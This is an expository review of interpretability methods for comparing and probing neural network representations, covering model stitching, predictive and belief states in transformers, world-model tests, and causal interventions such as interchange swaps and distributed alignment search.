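It is easy to infer too much from nearest neighbours, as an earlier study did. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used only the last token's vector from 20-token sequences, in five models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. Sequences that were nearest neighbours in certain middle layers were far apart in the input layer. From this, Cheng and colleagues concluded that these middle layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation.

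By the exact criterion, the last vector carries more information about the sequence in the middle layers than at the input. At the input, it is the same for all these sequences that end in the same token, but by the middle layers it almost surely identifies the entire sequence. The neighbours show that the last token no longer determines which sequences lie close together. This change in how the layer arranges its inputs is real, and a plausible sign of more abstract processing, but it isn't a loss of information.

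### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Training a stitching map on the task optimizes it only to make the receiver's answers correct, so the map may produce states that the receiver would never produce itself.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested whether the layer that stitches best into a given layer is that layer itself, which is a very lenient requirement. With task-trained maps, this was true for 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. CKA always met the requirement. The maps had started close to the identity, so training had moved them away from a good solution. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise a receiver's normal states. The detectors could usually distinguish stitched states from normal ones, often without error.

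In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) challenged the conclusion that people draw from stitching. They trained one network to classify plain colour patches and another to classify grey handwritten digits. Then they stitched the first into the second and trained the map on colour patches alone, with each colour assigned to a digit. The digit network had scored 99% on digits, and the stitched network scored 100% on colour patches.

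Stitching can work even when the sender is not a network. Smith and colleagues generated states for each class by adding noise to a random centre, then stitched them into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy stayed below 5% at the two earliest points in the network, but was 97% at the third and 100% from the fourth on, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50 on real photographs. They also stitched a digit classifier into itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 had to come out as an 8, and this worked too, especially in later layers.

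They attribute this to the sender's states forming well-separated clusters, one per class. An affine map can send each cluster to a state that the receiver assigns to the required class. When they made the clusters overlap by adding more noise, stitching accuracy fell.

These results are consistent with the definition of functional similarity. If colour and digit shape both determine the label throughout a dataset, then a layer that records colour and a layer that records shape have exactly the same information about the label, and both conditional informations are zero. But the experiments refute the inference that the two networks have therefore learned the same thing, since two layers can have the same information about a target and share nothing else about the input. Stitching establishes what the receiver *could* use, given a helpful map, and the digit network could not use the colours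 until such a map was trained.

Balogh and Jelasity argue that if even a task-trained map between two layers fails, this is evidence that the layers are functionally different. This inference is safer than concluding that layers are similar because a map succeeds, but it can still be wrong. Smith and colleagues add that training may have failed to find a map that exists.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the map without labels, so that it brings the sender's state as close as possible to the receiver's own state for the same input, and then measuring the stitched network's accuracy. With this *direct matching*, every layer was most similar to itself. Across ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts, the fitting error alone identified the corresponding layer 93% of the time, compared with 35% for task-trained stitching. In vision transformers, the figures were 25% and 10%,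 while guessing would give about 8%.

Direct matching compares the networks only on the inputs used to fit the map. If a coloured pixel reveals the class in every one of those images, a map can match a network that relies on the pixel to one that recognises the animal.

**Matching what the sender ignores.** In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026; first version 2025), Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg change the images used to train the map. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the sender gives it almost the same state as the original. They train the map on these new images to reproduce what the receiver, working alone, does with them, then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

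This is an approximate test of refinement. If two images have the same state in the sender, any map gives the receiver the same state for both. If the receiver on its own would treat those images differently, no map can reproduce its behaviour, so the sender's partition does not refine the receiver's. Ordinary photographs rarely reveal this conflict, because a trained network seldom gives two of them nearly the same state.

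Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several senders into one receiver trained on CIFAR-10. Under both ordinary stitching and direct matching, a sender that relied on a coloured pixel wrongly appeared highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers. With the new training images, that sender's similarity fell to chance. Similarity fell much less for a sender of the same kind as the receiver, trained from a different random start. The method also greatly reduced the map's ability to exploit pixel patterns that neither network had seen before.

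Nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check these scores against, so the paper relies on cases where intuition is clear. Images generated from noise can also look nothing like photographs, and two networks might treat photographs alike but respond differently to such images. The experiments cover only image classifiers. Language models would require prompts that produce nearly equal states, which are harder to find because tokens can't be adjusted gradually. The network that Huang and colleagues trained to propose inputs with similar states could perhaps supply these prompts.

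### Choosing a comparison

A claim that two layers are similar needs to specify which part of each layer is being compared, on which inputs, and with respect to either a target or a family of maps. Once these are fixed, the question usually determines the method.

| Question | Comparison | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does one layer draw every distinction the other draws? | Refinement of partitions | Whole layers of an injective network all tie |
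| Do the layers have the same information about a target? | Conditional information in both directions | It is hard to estimate for large states, and equal accuracy does not establish it |
| Could this receiver do its task from that layer? | Task-trained stitching | Separate clusters for each class may be enough |
| Can a simple map rebuild one layer's states from the other's? | R² in both directions for a stated family, or CKA and RSA as quick substitutes | Large variations count most, whether or not the network uses them |
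| Do the layers place the same inputs close together? | Information imbalance | The answer depends on scale and on which token positions are included |
| Does the receiver ignore everything that the sender ignores? | Invariance-aware stitching | The artificial inputs may be unlike anything either network normally sees |

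## Do sequence models group histories as prediction requires?

For a model that predicts the next token, the training task supplies a target. The inputs are *histories*, the strings of symbols seen so far, and the target is everything that follows. If we also know the process that generates the text, we can write down the minimal sufficient partition, which is the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps everything relevant to the target.

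### Predictive states

Two histories u and v belong to the same *predictive state* when they leave the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | u) = P(future | v).

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced these classes in 1989 as "causal states". Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that they are sufficient for prediction, minimal and unique. The states can also be updated without going back to the history. The current state gives the probability of each next symbol x, and of x followed by any further string. Dividing the probability of x followed by a string by the probability of x gives the probability of that string after x. These probabilities determine the next state.

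Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s never has two 1s in a row. The first symbol, and any symbol after a 0, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while the symbol after a 1 is always 0.

| Predictive state | Histories | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | State after a 0 | State after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | the empty history and all that end in 0 | 1/2 | Free | Blocked |
| Blocked | all that end in 1 | 0 | Free | impossible |

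The process continues in the same way after 0, 10 and 0100, so these histories share a state. There is one other state, and we cannot merge the two because their next-symbol forecasts differ. Together they cover all 144 possible histories of length ten.

An observer who starts watching a long-running process needs a third state for the empty history. The process is Free two thirds of the time, so the first symbol is 1 with probability 1/3. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such a state *transient*, because the process leaves it and never returns. The other two states are *recurrent*, and their entropy is about 0.92 bits. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), Crutchfield's history of the field, explains that this entropy is the amount of information the process stores.

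Formal language theory groups strings in a similar way, but without probabilities. Two strings are in the same *Myhill–Nerode class* of a language if exactly the same continuations turn them into strings of the language. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the language has finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. In the example, the classes are Free, Blocked and a third for strings that already contain 11, which no continuation can turn into strings of the language.

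Two histories in the same Myhill–Nerode class allow the same continuations, but they are in different predictive states if the probabilities of those continuations differ. For example, if a 1 were more likely after 00 than after 10, histories ending in 00 and in 10 would be in different predictive states, even though the same strings would be allowed.

### Why the next symbol is not enough

Now suppose that at least two 0s must separate any two 1s. The next symbol must be 0 after both the history 1 and the history 10, but the continuation 01 is legal only after 10. Grouping histories by next-symbol forecast therefore gives two cells, while predicting the whole future requires three. The two-cell grouping also cannot be updated from the next symbol alone, because after 10 a further 0 allows either symbol to follow, while after 1 it must be followed by another 0.

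A transformer could still predict every next symbol from final states that barely distinguish these two histories, because attention can look up the earlier symbols again at the next position. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) make the general point that next-token training does not guarantee that the state at one position is sufficient for predicting the future. They prove that it is sufficient if the next-token forecasts are correct and the next state can be computed from the current state and the next token, because we can then alternate between forecasting a token and updating the state indefinitely.

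A model can also have near-perfect next-token accuracy without any record of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a board of seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is into a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but predicts a legal move in more than 99% of board states. Near-perfect accuracy therefore guarantees little, but a model whose set of possible next tokens is exactly right after every history has the right language, because a string is legal when each of its steps is legal.

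### Looking for an ideal observer's beliefs

In the examples so far, the observer soon knows which state the process is in, but with other processes the observer never becomes so certain. A *hidden Markov model* moves among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An ideal observer holds a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes's rule. If the row vector η is the current belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, the belief after x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries. Histories that produce the same belief give the same probabilities for future symbols.

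Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such processes and looked for the beliefs in the *residual stream*, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and its beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the final 64-number vector to the ideal belief reproduced the fractal. When fitted on only 20% of the inputs, the regression worked about as well on the held-out inputs. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, it mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

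Mess3 cannot show that the model represents more than its next-token forecast, because in this process the forecast determines the belief. A second process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which share a next-token forecast. The distances between the beliefs recovered from the model matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

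The regression recovered the beliefs only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers. The theory allows for this, since the last layer needs only the next-token forecast. But joining layers also gives the regression more inputs, so this result is weaker evidence than success at one layer would have been. The beliefs also don't have to be linearly readable. A hand-built transformer solves the exclusive-or process without this property, so its appearance in trained models is an empirical finding.

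Bayes's rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas an attention layer processes all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 compute beliefs under this constraint. Attention starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight for tokens further back. For one version of the process, each step back multiplied the weight by 0.55. The vectors after attention form a different fractal from the beliefs, whose fractal appears only after the feedforward part of the layer.

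### Testing groupings from outputs alone

Vafa and colleagues instead ignored internal states. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence begins with the origin and destination, so the true state is the current intersection and the destination. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths under randomly varied travel costs, or random walks.

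The *sequence compression* test takes two routes that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checks that the model gives every token in them a probability above 0.01 after the second route too. If any token fails this check, the pair scores zero.

The *sequence distinction* test takes histories that lead to two different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. For the histories 10 and 1 in the two-zeros example, the only such continuation is 01. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations that the model separates in this way that are legal from the first state but not from the second.

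They also tested two existing transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on synthetic games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
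| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The random-walk model makes the distinctions between histories that the map requires, but also some that it doesn't. Its compression score was 100% for one-token continuations and 50% for full continuations.

Taxi models with better scores also coped better with detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's choices, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random legal turns replaced half of its choices.

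Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Vafa and colleagues write that every model's compression score was 40% or below, but their table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date.

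The tests check whether models group histories into Myhill–Nerode classes, but training rewards grouping them by predictive state. An ideal predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it would also score badly on distinction. The order of moves in a championship game may reveal something about the players, so an ideal predictor might treat two openings differently even if they reach the same board. This mismatch does not explain the shortest-path model's poor compression score, since the shortest way on from an intersection does not depend on how the taxi got there. But it does make the random-walk and synthetic models fairer tests.

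Compression is also a strict criterion. If each step of a continuation had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, a pair of routes would pass all 30 continuations of 50 steps only 22% of the time.

### What went wrong on the taxi rides

Some of the random-walk model's low score may be due to short training. Teoh and colleagues trained models on the same routes for six passes instead of one, and their standard transformer scored 0.65 on their version of the compression test. Adding an objective to predict the model's own next state raised the score to 0.71. A model trained with a third method scored only 0.32. All of these models had 100% next-token accuracy.

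Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the internal state of a random-walk model. From the state at layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also decoded 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. Both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

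The failures came later, during the continuations. Training rides started about 9 moves from their destination, but test rides were often still far from theirs after many moves. On those rides, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the routes still decoded correctly 99.8% of the time. Adding the correct position signal after every move raised the ordinary score from 0.524 to 0.691. A failed compression test therefore does not show that the model represented the two histories as different places.

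The diagnosis does not explain away the failures of the other taxi models. In the shortest-path model, only 12.7% of intersections could be identified with 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues had used a linear probe to find the right intersection in 91% of examples from such a model, but that figure averages over examples rather than intersections and comes from a different layer and method.

The theory of predictive states makes no prediction about such unusual histories. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (2026) argues more generally that knowing which states an ideal predictor needs is not enough to predict how a trained network will handle states that were absent from its training.

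In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how models group histories by looking at how they learn new labels. They gave each true state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled examples, and checked whether it labelled other examples according to their state. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike, and it did so more often when the boards had the same legal next moves.

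This resembles the two-cell grouping in the two-zeros example, but the model may not have merged the boards. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves had similar internal directions, even though the exact intersection was still readable. If Othello boards are arranged the same way, a network fine-tuned on a few examples would tend to give neighbouring boards the same label.

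### How a model that merges nothing can pass

Although a language model almost surely gives each history its own state at the last token, it can still pass both kinds of test.

Suppose that in the example with no adjacent 1s, the internal state is a pair (s, r), where s is 0 for Free and 1 for Blocked, and r is a tiny number unique to each history. No two histories then share a state. But if the output layer ignores r, all Free histories get the same forecasts, and the model passes the compression test perfectly. A linear regression can also recover s perfectly by giving r no weight, so a very simple function of the state groups the histories correctly.

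The small transformers appear to work in a similar way. A belief about three hidden states takes up two dimensions, so the regression can ignore the other 62 of the residual stream's 64 dimensions. In the exclusive-or process, the points recovered for a single belief scatter around their average instead of coinciding. The experiments therefore support the claim that a simple readout can recover the predictive grouping, but they don't show how much else the state contains.

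### From small processes to large language models

The 2024 belief experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than a model has, so the model would have to compress it. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues studied one form of compression. Their training data came from five hidden processes running in parallel, with each token encoding one output from each process. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's states.

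The transformers tended to represent the five beliefs separately even when separate beliefs were not sufficient for the best prediction. If some tokens are replaced at random, an observer cannot tell which ones are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and with heavier noise they later added more. For a time, their main directions of variation left out distinctions that would have improved prediction. But in these processes each separate belief corresponds to one forecast of the next output, so the experiment does not test whether the models represent information beyond what that forecast requires.

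In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without further training. They prompted each language model with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the ideal beliefs with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

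High probe scores alone are not decisive, because in three of the four families of processes the probes also did surprisingly well when the prompt preserved only the dependence between neighbouring letters, or no dependence at all. The comparison with next-token forecasts gives stronger evidence. In two families, Wing and Strata, the models' states predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. In a third family, this was true of about half the processes for most models. In Mess3, no linear probe could distinguish the beliefs from the next-token forecasts.

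Qwen3.5 9B typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that in most cases a trained linear readout of an intermediate layer predicted better than the model's own output. They chose processes that are fairly predictable and that the models could learn from the prompt, so the results may not extend to arbitrary processes.

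For ordinary text, nobody has a list of true predictive states to compare with a model's states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the belief experiments to interacting agents, but it also starts from a process specified in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a language model's states on natural text for groups of features that form a simplex, the shape that beliefs about a few hidden states would fill. A simplex can also arise without a mixture of beliefs, when several features cover different ranges of one variable. Only one group passed both a test of prediction and a test of intervention, and the paper treats even that result as preliminary.

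## Does the model use the distinctions its layers draw?

A probe can recover a taxi's position or an ideal observer's beliefs from a model's internal state, but this does not show that later layers do anything with what the probe reads. A small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe makes the gap easy to see. It receives four binary digits, x₁ to x₄, and reports whether the left pair and the right pair match, meaning that both contain equal digits or both contain unequal ones. For the left pair, the first layer computes

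p₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and p₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

It computes q₁ and q₂ from x₃ and x₄ in the same way.

| Left pair | State (p₁, p₂) | Sum p₁ + p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 01 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The later layers use only the sums p₁ + p₂ and q₁ + q₂, and the network outputs yes when the two sums are equal. A linear probe on the first layer can distinguish 10 from 01 every time, but this distinction never affects the output.

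Philosophers often reserve the word "representation" for information that a system uses. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone who uses the map only to navigate does nothing related to ink. Similarly, the small network carries information about the order of the digits but has no behaviour related to that order.

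### What behaviour leaves open

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, asks what we can learn about a model's layers from its outputs. He writes a predictor as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h is the representation and c is the head that turns states into outputs. A *fiber* is the set of all pairs (h, c) under consideration that produce the same predictor. His criterion is that the predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when the property is the same for every pair in the fiber. If the property differs between two pairs, we can't tell from the outputs alone which pair the model uses.

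In the running example, a network could report the parity of x by passing on the state of layer C, or by taking the state of layer A modulo 2. Both networks give the same answer to all eight inputs, but only A keeps the middle digit. The same trick works for any network. Take any function q of the input, append it to the state, and let the head ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

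The predictor and its loss stay the same, but the new representation may reveal things that the old one did not. A model's ordinary answers therefore cannot rule out latent knowledge.

Behaviour sets a lower limit on the distinctions a representation draws. If two inputs receive different outputs, every representation in the fiber must separate them, because a head maps each state to only one output. Behaviour sets an upper limit only under further assumptions. For instance, if we know that the head maps different states to different outputs, then the representation and the output partition the inputs in the same way.

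To illustrate the criterion, Sevetlidis appended each image's style label to the states of a classifier trained on OfficeHome, a collection of images in several styles. A probe's accuracy at naming the style rose from 66.7% to 100%, but the classifier's predictions did not change. He says the construction guarantees this result. His experiment with Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds against land or water, is more informative about real training. He trained classifiers in five ways and matched them on performance, with average accuracies between 87.7% and 89.0%.

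| Training | Probe accuracy on background | Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| Narrow bottleneck | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Penalty for changing when the image is altered | 89.3% | 63.1% |

A classifier that relies on the background should do badly on waterbirds over land. The bottleneck made the background harder for a probe to read but did not improve worst-case accuracy. That accuracy varies by about 8 to 12 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but these figures give no reason to treat a probe's score as a measure of how much a model relies on what the probe reads.

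### Deleting directions

To find out what the later layers use, we have to change the state and watch the output. The crudest change is to delete part of the state. Bell (*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, 2026) took the last token's state at a middle layer and used the gradient of the loss to find the 128 directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. Bell then either removed those directions from the state or kept only them, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table gives the median change in the next-token forecast, measured as the extra log loss, in nats, from using the new forecast when the original one is correct.

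| Model | Removing the 128 directions | Keeping only the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.058 | 8.85 |
| GPT-2 Small | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 6.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.01 | 4.26 |

Removing the most sensitive directions does almost no damage in the three larger models, although one would expect it to do the most. In GPT-2, removing them does more damage than keeping only them. Bell points out that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it need not predict the effect of a large one like deletion. He suggests that the later layers of the newer models can recover from the deletion.

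The small calibration sample may explain these results. For the three larger models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 pieces of text, although their states contain 4,096 or 5,120 numbers. When he tested directions estimated this way on 200 other pieces of text, they accounted for only 5% to 7% of the squared gradient, while a random set of 128 directions would account for about 3%. The directions he removed may therefore not have been especially sensitive on new text. Keeping only 128 directions out of thousands discards nearly the whole state, so the damage in the last column is also expected. Sampling probably doesn't explain everything, because three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which he calibrated on 2,000 texts, show the same pattern (0.006 to 0.023 nats for removing the directions, 1.4 to 3.8 for keeping only them).

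Deletion is also a poor test of whether a model uses a *distinction*. Suppose one direction has the value 5 for every input and the later layers rely on it. Setting it to 0 could make the forecast much worse, even though the direction doesn't distinguish any input from another. Deletion can also create a state that no input produces, and the network's response to that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

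### Swapping states between inputs

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's state with the state that another input would have produced there. Researchers use it to test whether the network follows a proposed algorithm:

1. Run the network on a *base* input.
2. Run it on a *source* input and record the state of the chosen part.
3. Run the base input again, but put the recorded state in place of that part's own state and let everything downstream respond.
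4. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two answers agree.

For the small network, the natural algorithm has one variable for whether the left pair is equal, another for whether the right pair is equal, and a last step that compares the two variables. In one example swap, 1011 is the base, 0001 is the source, and the source's left-pair state replaces the base's.

| Run | (p₁, p₂) | (q₁, q₂) | Answer |
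|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1011 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| Source, 0001 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | no |
| Base with the source's left state | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes |

The algorithm also outputs yes, because it takes "equal" for the left pair from the source and keeps "equal" for the right pair from the base. Neither input produces that answer alone, so the swap did not simply copy the source's answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer, here 100%.

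If the source is 0111 instead, its left state is (0, 1), and the answer for the base stays no. The same holds whatever the right pair is, so the later layers do not use the order of the digits. We can therefore group two states of a part together when exchanging them never changes the output, whatever the rest of the network contains. These groups resemble the Myhill–Nerode classes of the previous section, with the rest of the network in place of the continuation. The three possible states of the left pair form two groups.

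The test has to swap only part of a layer's state. If nothing bypasses the layer, swapping its whole state reproduces the model's output on the source input, and we learn nothing about what happens inside the layer.

### Swapping within cells

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses the swap to test a proposed partition directly. The researcher states which inputs each component of the network should treat alike. They then replace the activation of every component in the hypothesis with one from a randomly chosen input in the same cell, and measure how well the network still performs. If the inputs in each cell differ only in ways the network ignores, it should still perform well.

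Here are three hypotheses about the left part of the small network, with all inputs equally likely.

| Proposed cells for the left pair | Network accuracy after the swaps |
|---|---|
| {00, 11} {01, 10} | 100% |
| {00, 11} {01} {10} | 100% |
| {00, 01} {10, 11} | 50% |

Under the third hypothesis, the left part registers only x₁. Half of the swaps within its cells change whether a pair is equal, and each of these flips the answer.

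The second hypothesis passes even though it draws a distinction that the network does not use. A hypothesis that puts every input in its own cell also passes, because the swaps then change nothing. Like sufficiency, passing shows that a partition keeps enough distinctions, but not that it is the coarsest one that does. To show that a boundary matters, we have to swap across it and see the output change. Researchers also usually report average loss, so in an imperfect model, swaps that lower the loss on some inputs can hide swaps that raise it on others.

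This test remains informative when every prompt has its own state in a language model, whereas the exact partition does not. Two prompts in a proposed cell will then have different activations, and the swap shows whether the difference affects the model's performance.

### When almost any algorithm fits

In the small network, each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons, but this is rarely true of trained networks. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a richer version of the matching task, no set of neurons in the middle layers corresponded to the algorithm's variables until the layer's states were rotated. The usual method therefore applies an invertible map to the state, swaps some of the new coordinates, and maps the result back. *Distributed alignment search* trains this map so that the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.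 Geiger and colleagues say that a network *implements* an algorithm, relative to a stated class of maps, when such a correspondence holds.

A lot depends on that class. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every invertible map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
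- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network answers correctly on ordinary inputs.

The construction proceeds layer by layer. Because a state identifies its input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and write it into one coordinate, storing everything else about the input in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates hold a combination that may not belong to any real input. The inverse map can then send that combination to a state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen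 state into an answer.

Injectivity is essential here. The small matching network maps the left pairs 00 and 11 to the same state at its first layer, so no map can find x₁ there. An algorithm that stored x₁ at that point would require sources with these left pairs to have different effects on a base whose left pair is 10, but their left states are identical. This obstacle almost surely doesn't arise in transformers, because their layers map different prompts to different states.

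The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. On the richer matching task, rotations aligned the algorithm poorly with the third layer of a trained network, while flexible nonlinear maps did well at every layer. With the most complex maps, even an untrained network passed more than 80% of the swaps. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's variable records who the giver is. The models had 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more had learned the task. Yet flexible maps produced perfect agreement in untrained models of every size. A network with random weights has no procedure for finding the recipient, so the maps must have supplied it.

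For one matching-task algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, agreement stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

Probes of unlimited power raised the same problem. Interventions were supposed to avoid it by testing effects on the output, but an unrestricted map brings it back because the map can both compute the variable and produce the effect. Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel, and note that probing researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

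The obvious reply is to fix the class of maps in advance. The claim that a network implements an algorithm under rotations, for example, could then be false. Claims about usable information likewise always refer to a stated family of readers. Results from training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model give this approach some support. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached near-perfect agreement at every stage, even before training, whereas the agreement of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally explain why it should favour linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

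They also propose a stricter test of the map's generalisation. Agreement was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training, as one would expect if the map had memorised how to treat particular names. The maps did generalise to new sentences built from familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test is too easy. I expect a mechanism that really tracks the giver to work for any name the model can handle.

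### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem remains even when the maps are restricted to linear ones. They imagine adding to a language model one neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no connections to anything later in the model, so it is unused, like Sevetlidis's coordinate. A swap under a linear map can still make the neuron appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

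A version with two numbers shows how. Let g be the unused neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the number that later layers use to choose the verb, singular below 0 and plural above. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. The map replaces these coordinates with

u = g and w = n − g,

from which we can recover n = w + u. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 0. Swap in u = 1 from a sentence about a woman, keep w = 0, and map back. Now n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Swapping g directly would have left n at −1. The map forced n to move by holding w fixed, so it created the link between gender and verb that the test then reported.

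They call such a result a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to how far the state has to move along the second. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation.

Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in a more plausible case than the made-up rule about gender. Llama 3.1 8B might use a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The base 27 + 64 requires a carry and the source 18 + 11 does not, so a successful swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made the swap work well. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from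 those without was at right angles to the direction that moved the answer by ten. Similar maps could also use the carry distinction to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying would never do.

Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. So a swap can control the answer through directions whose deletion barely affects accuracy. The model may still use these directions when they are intact, since models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

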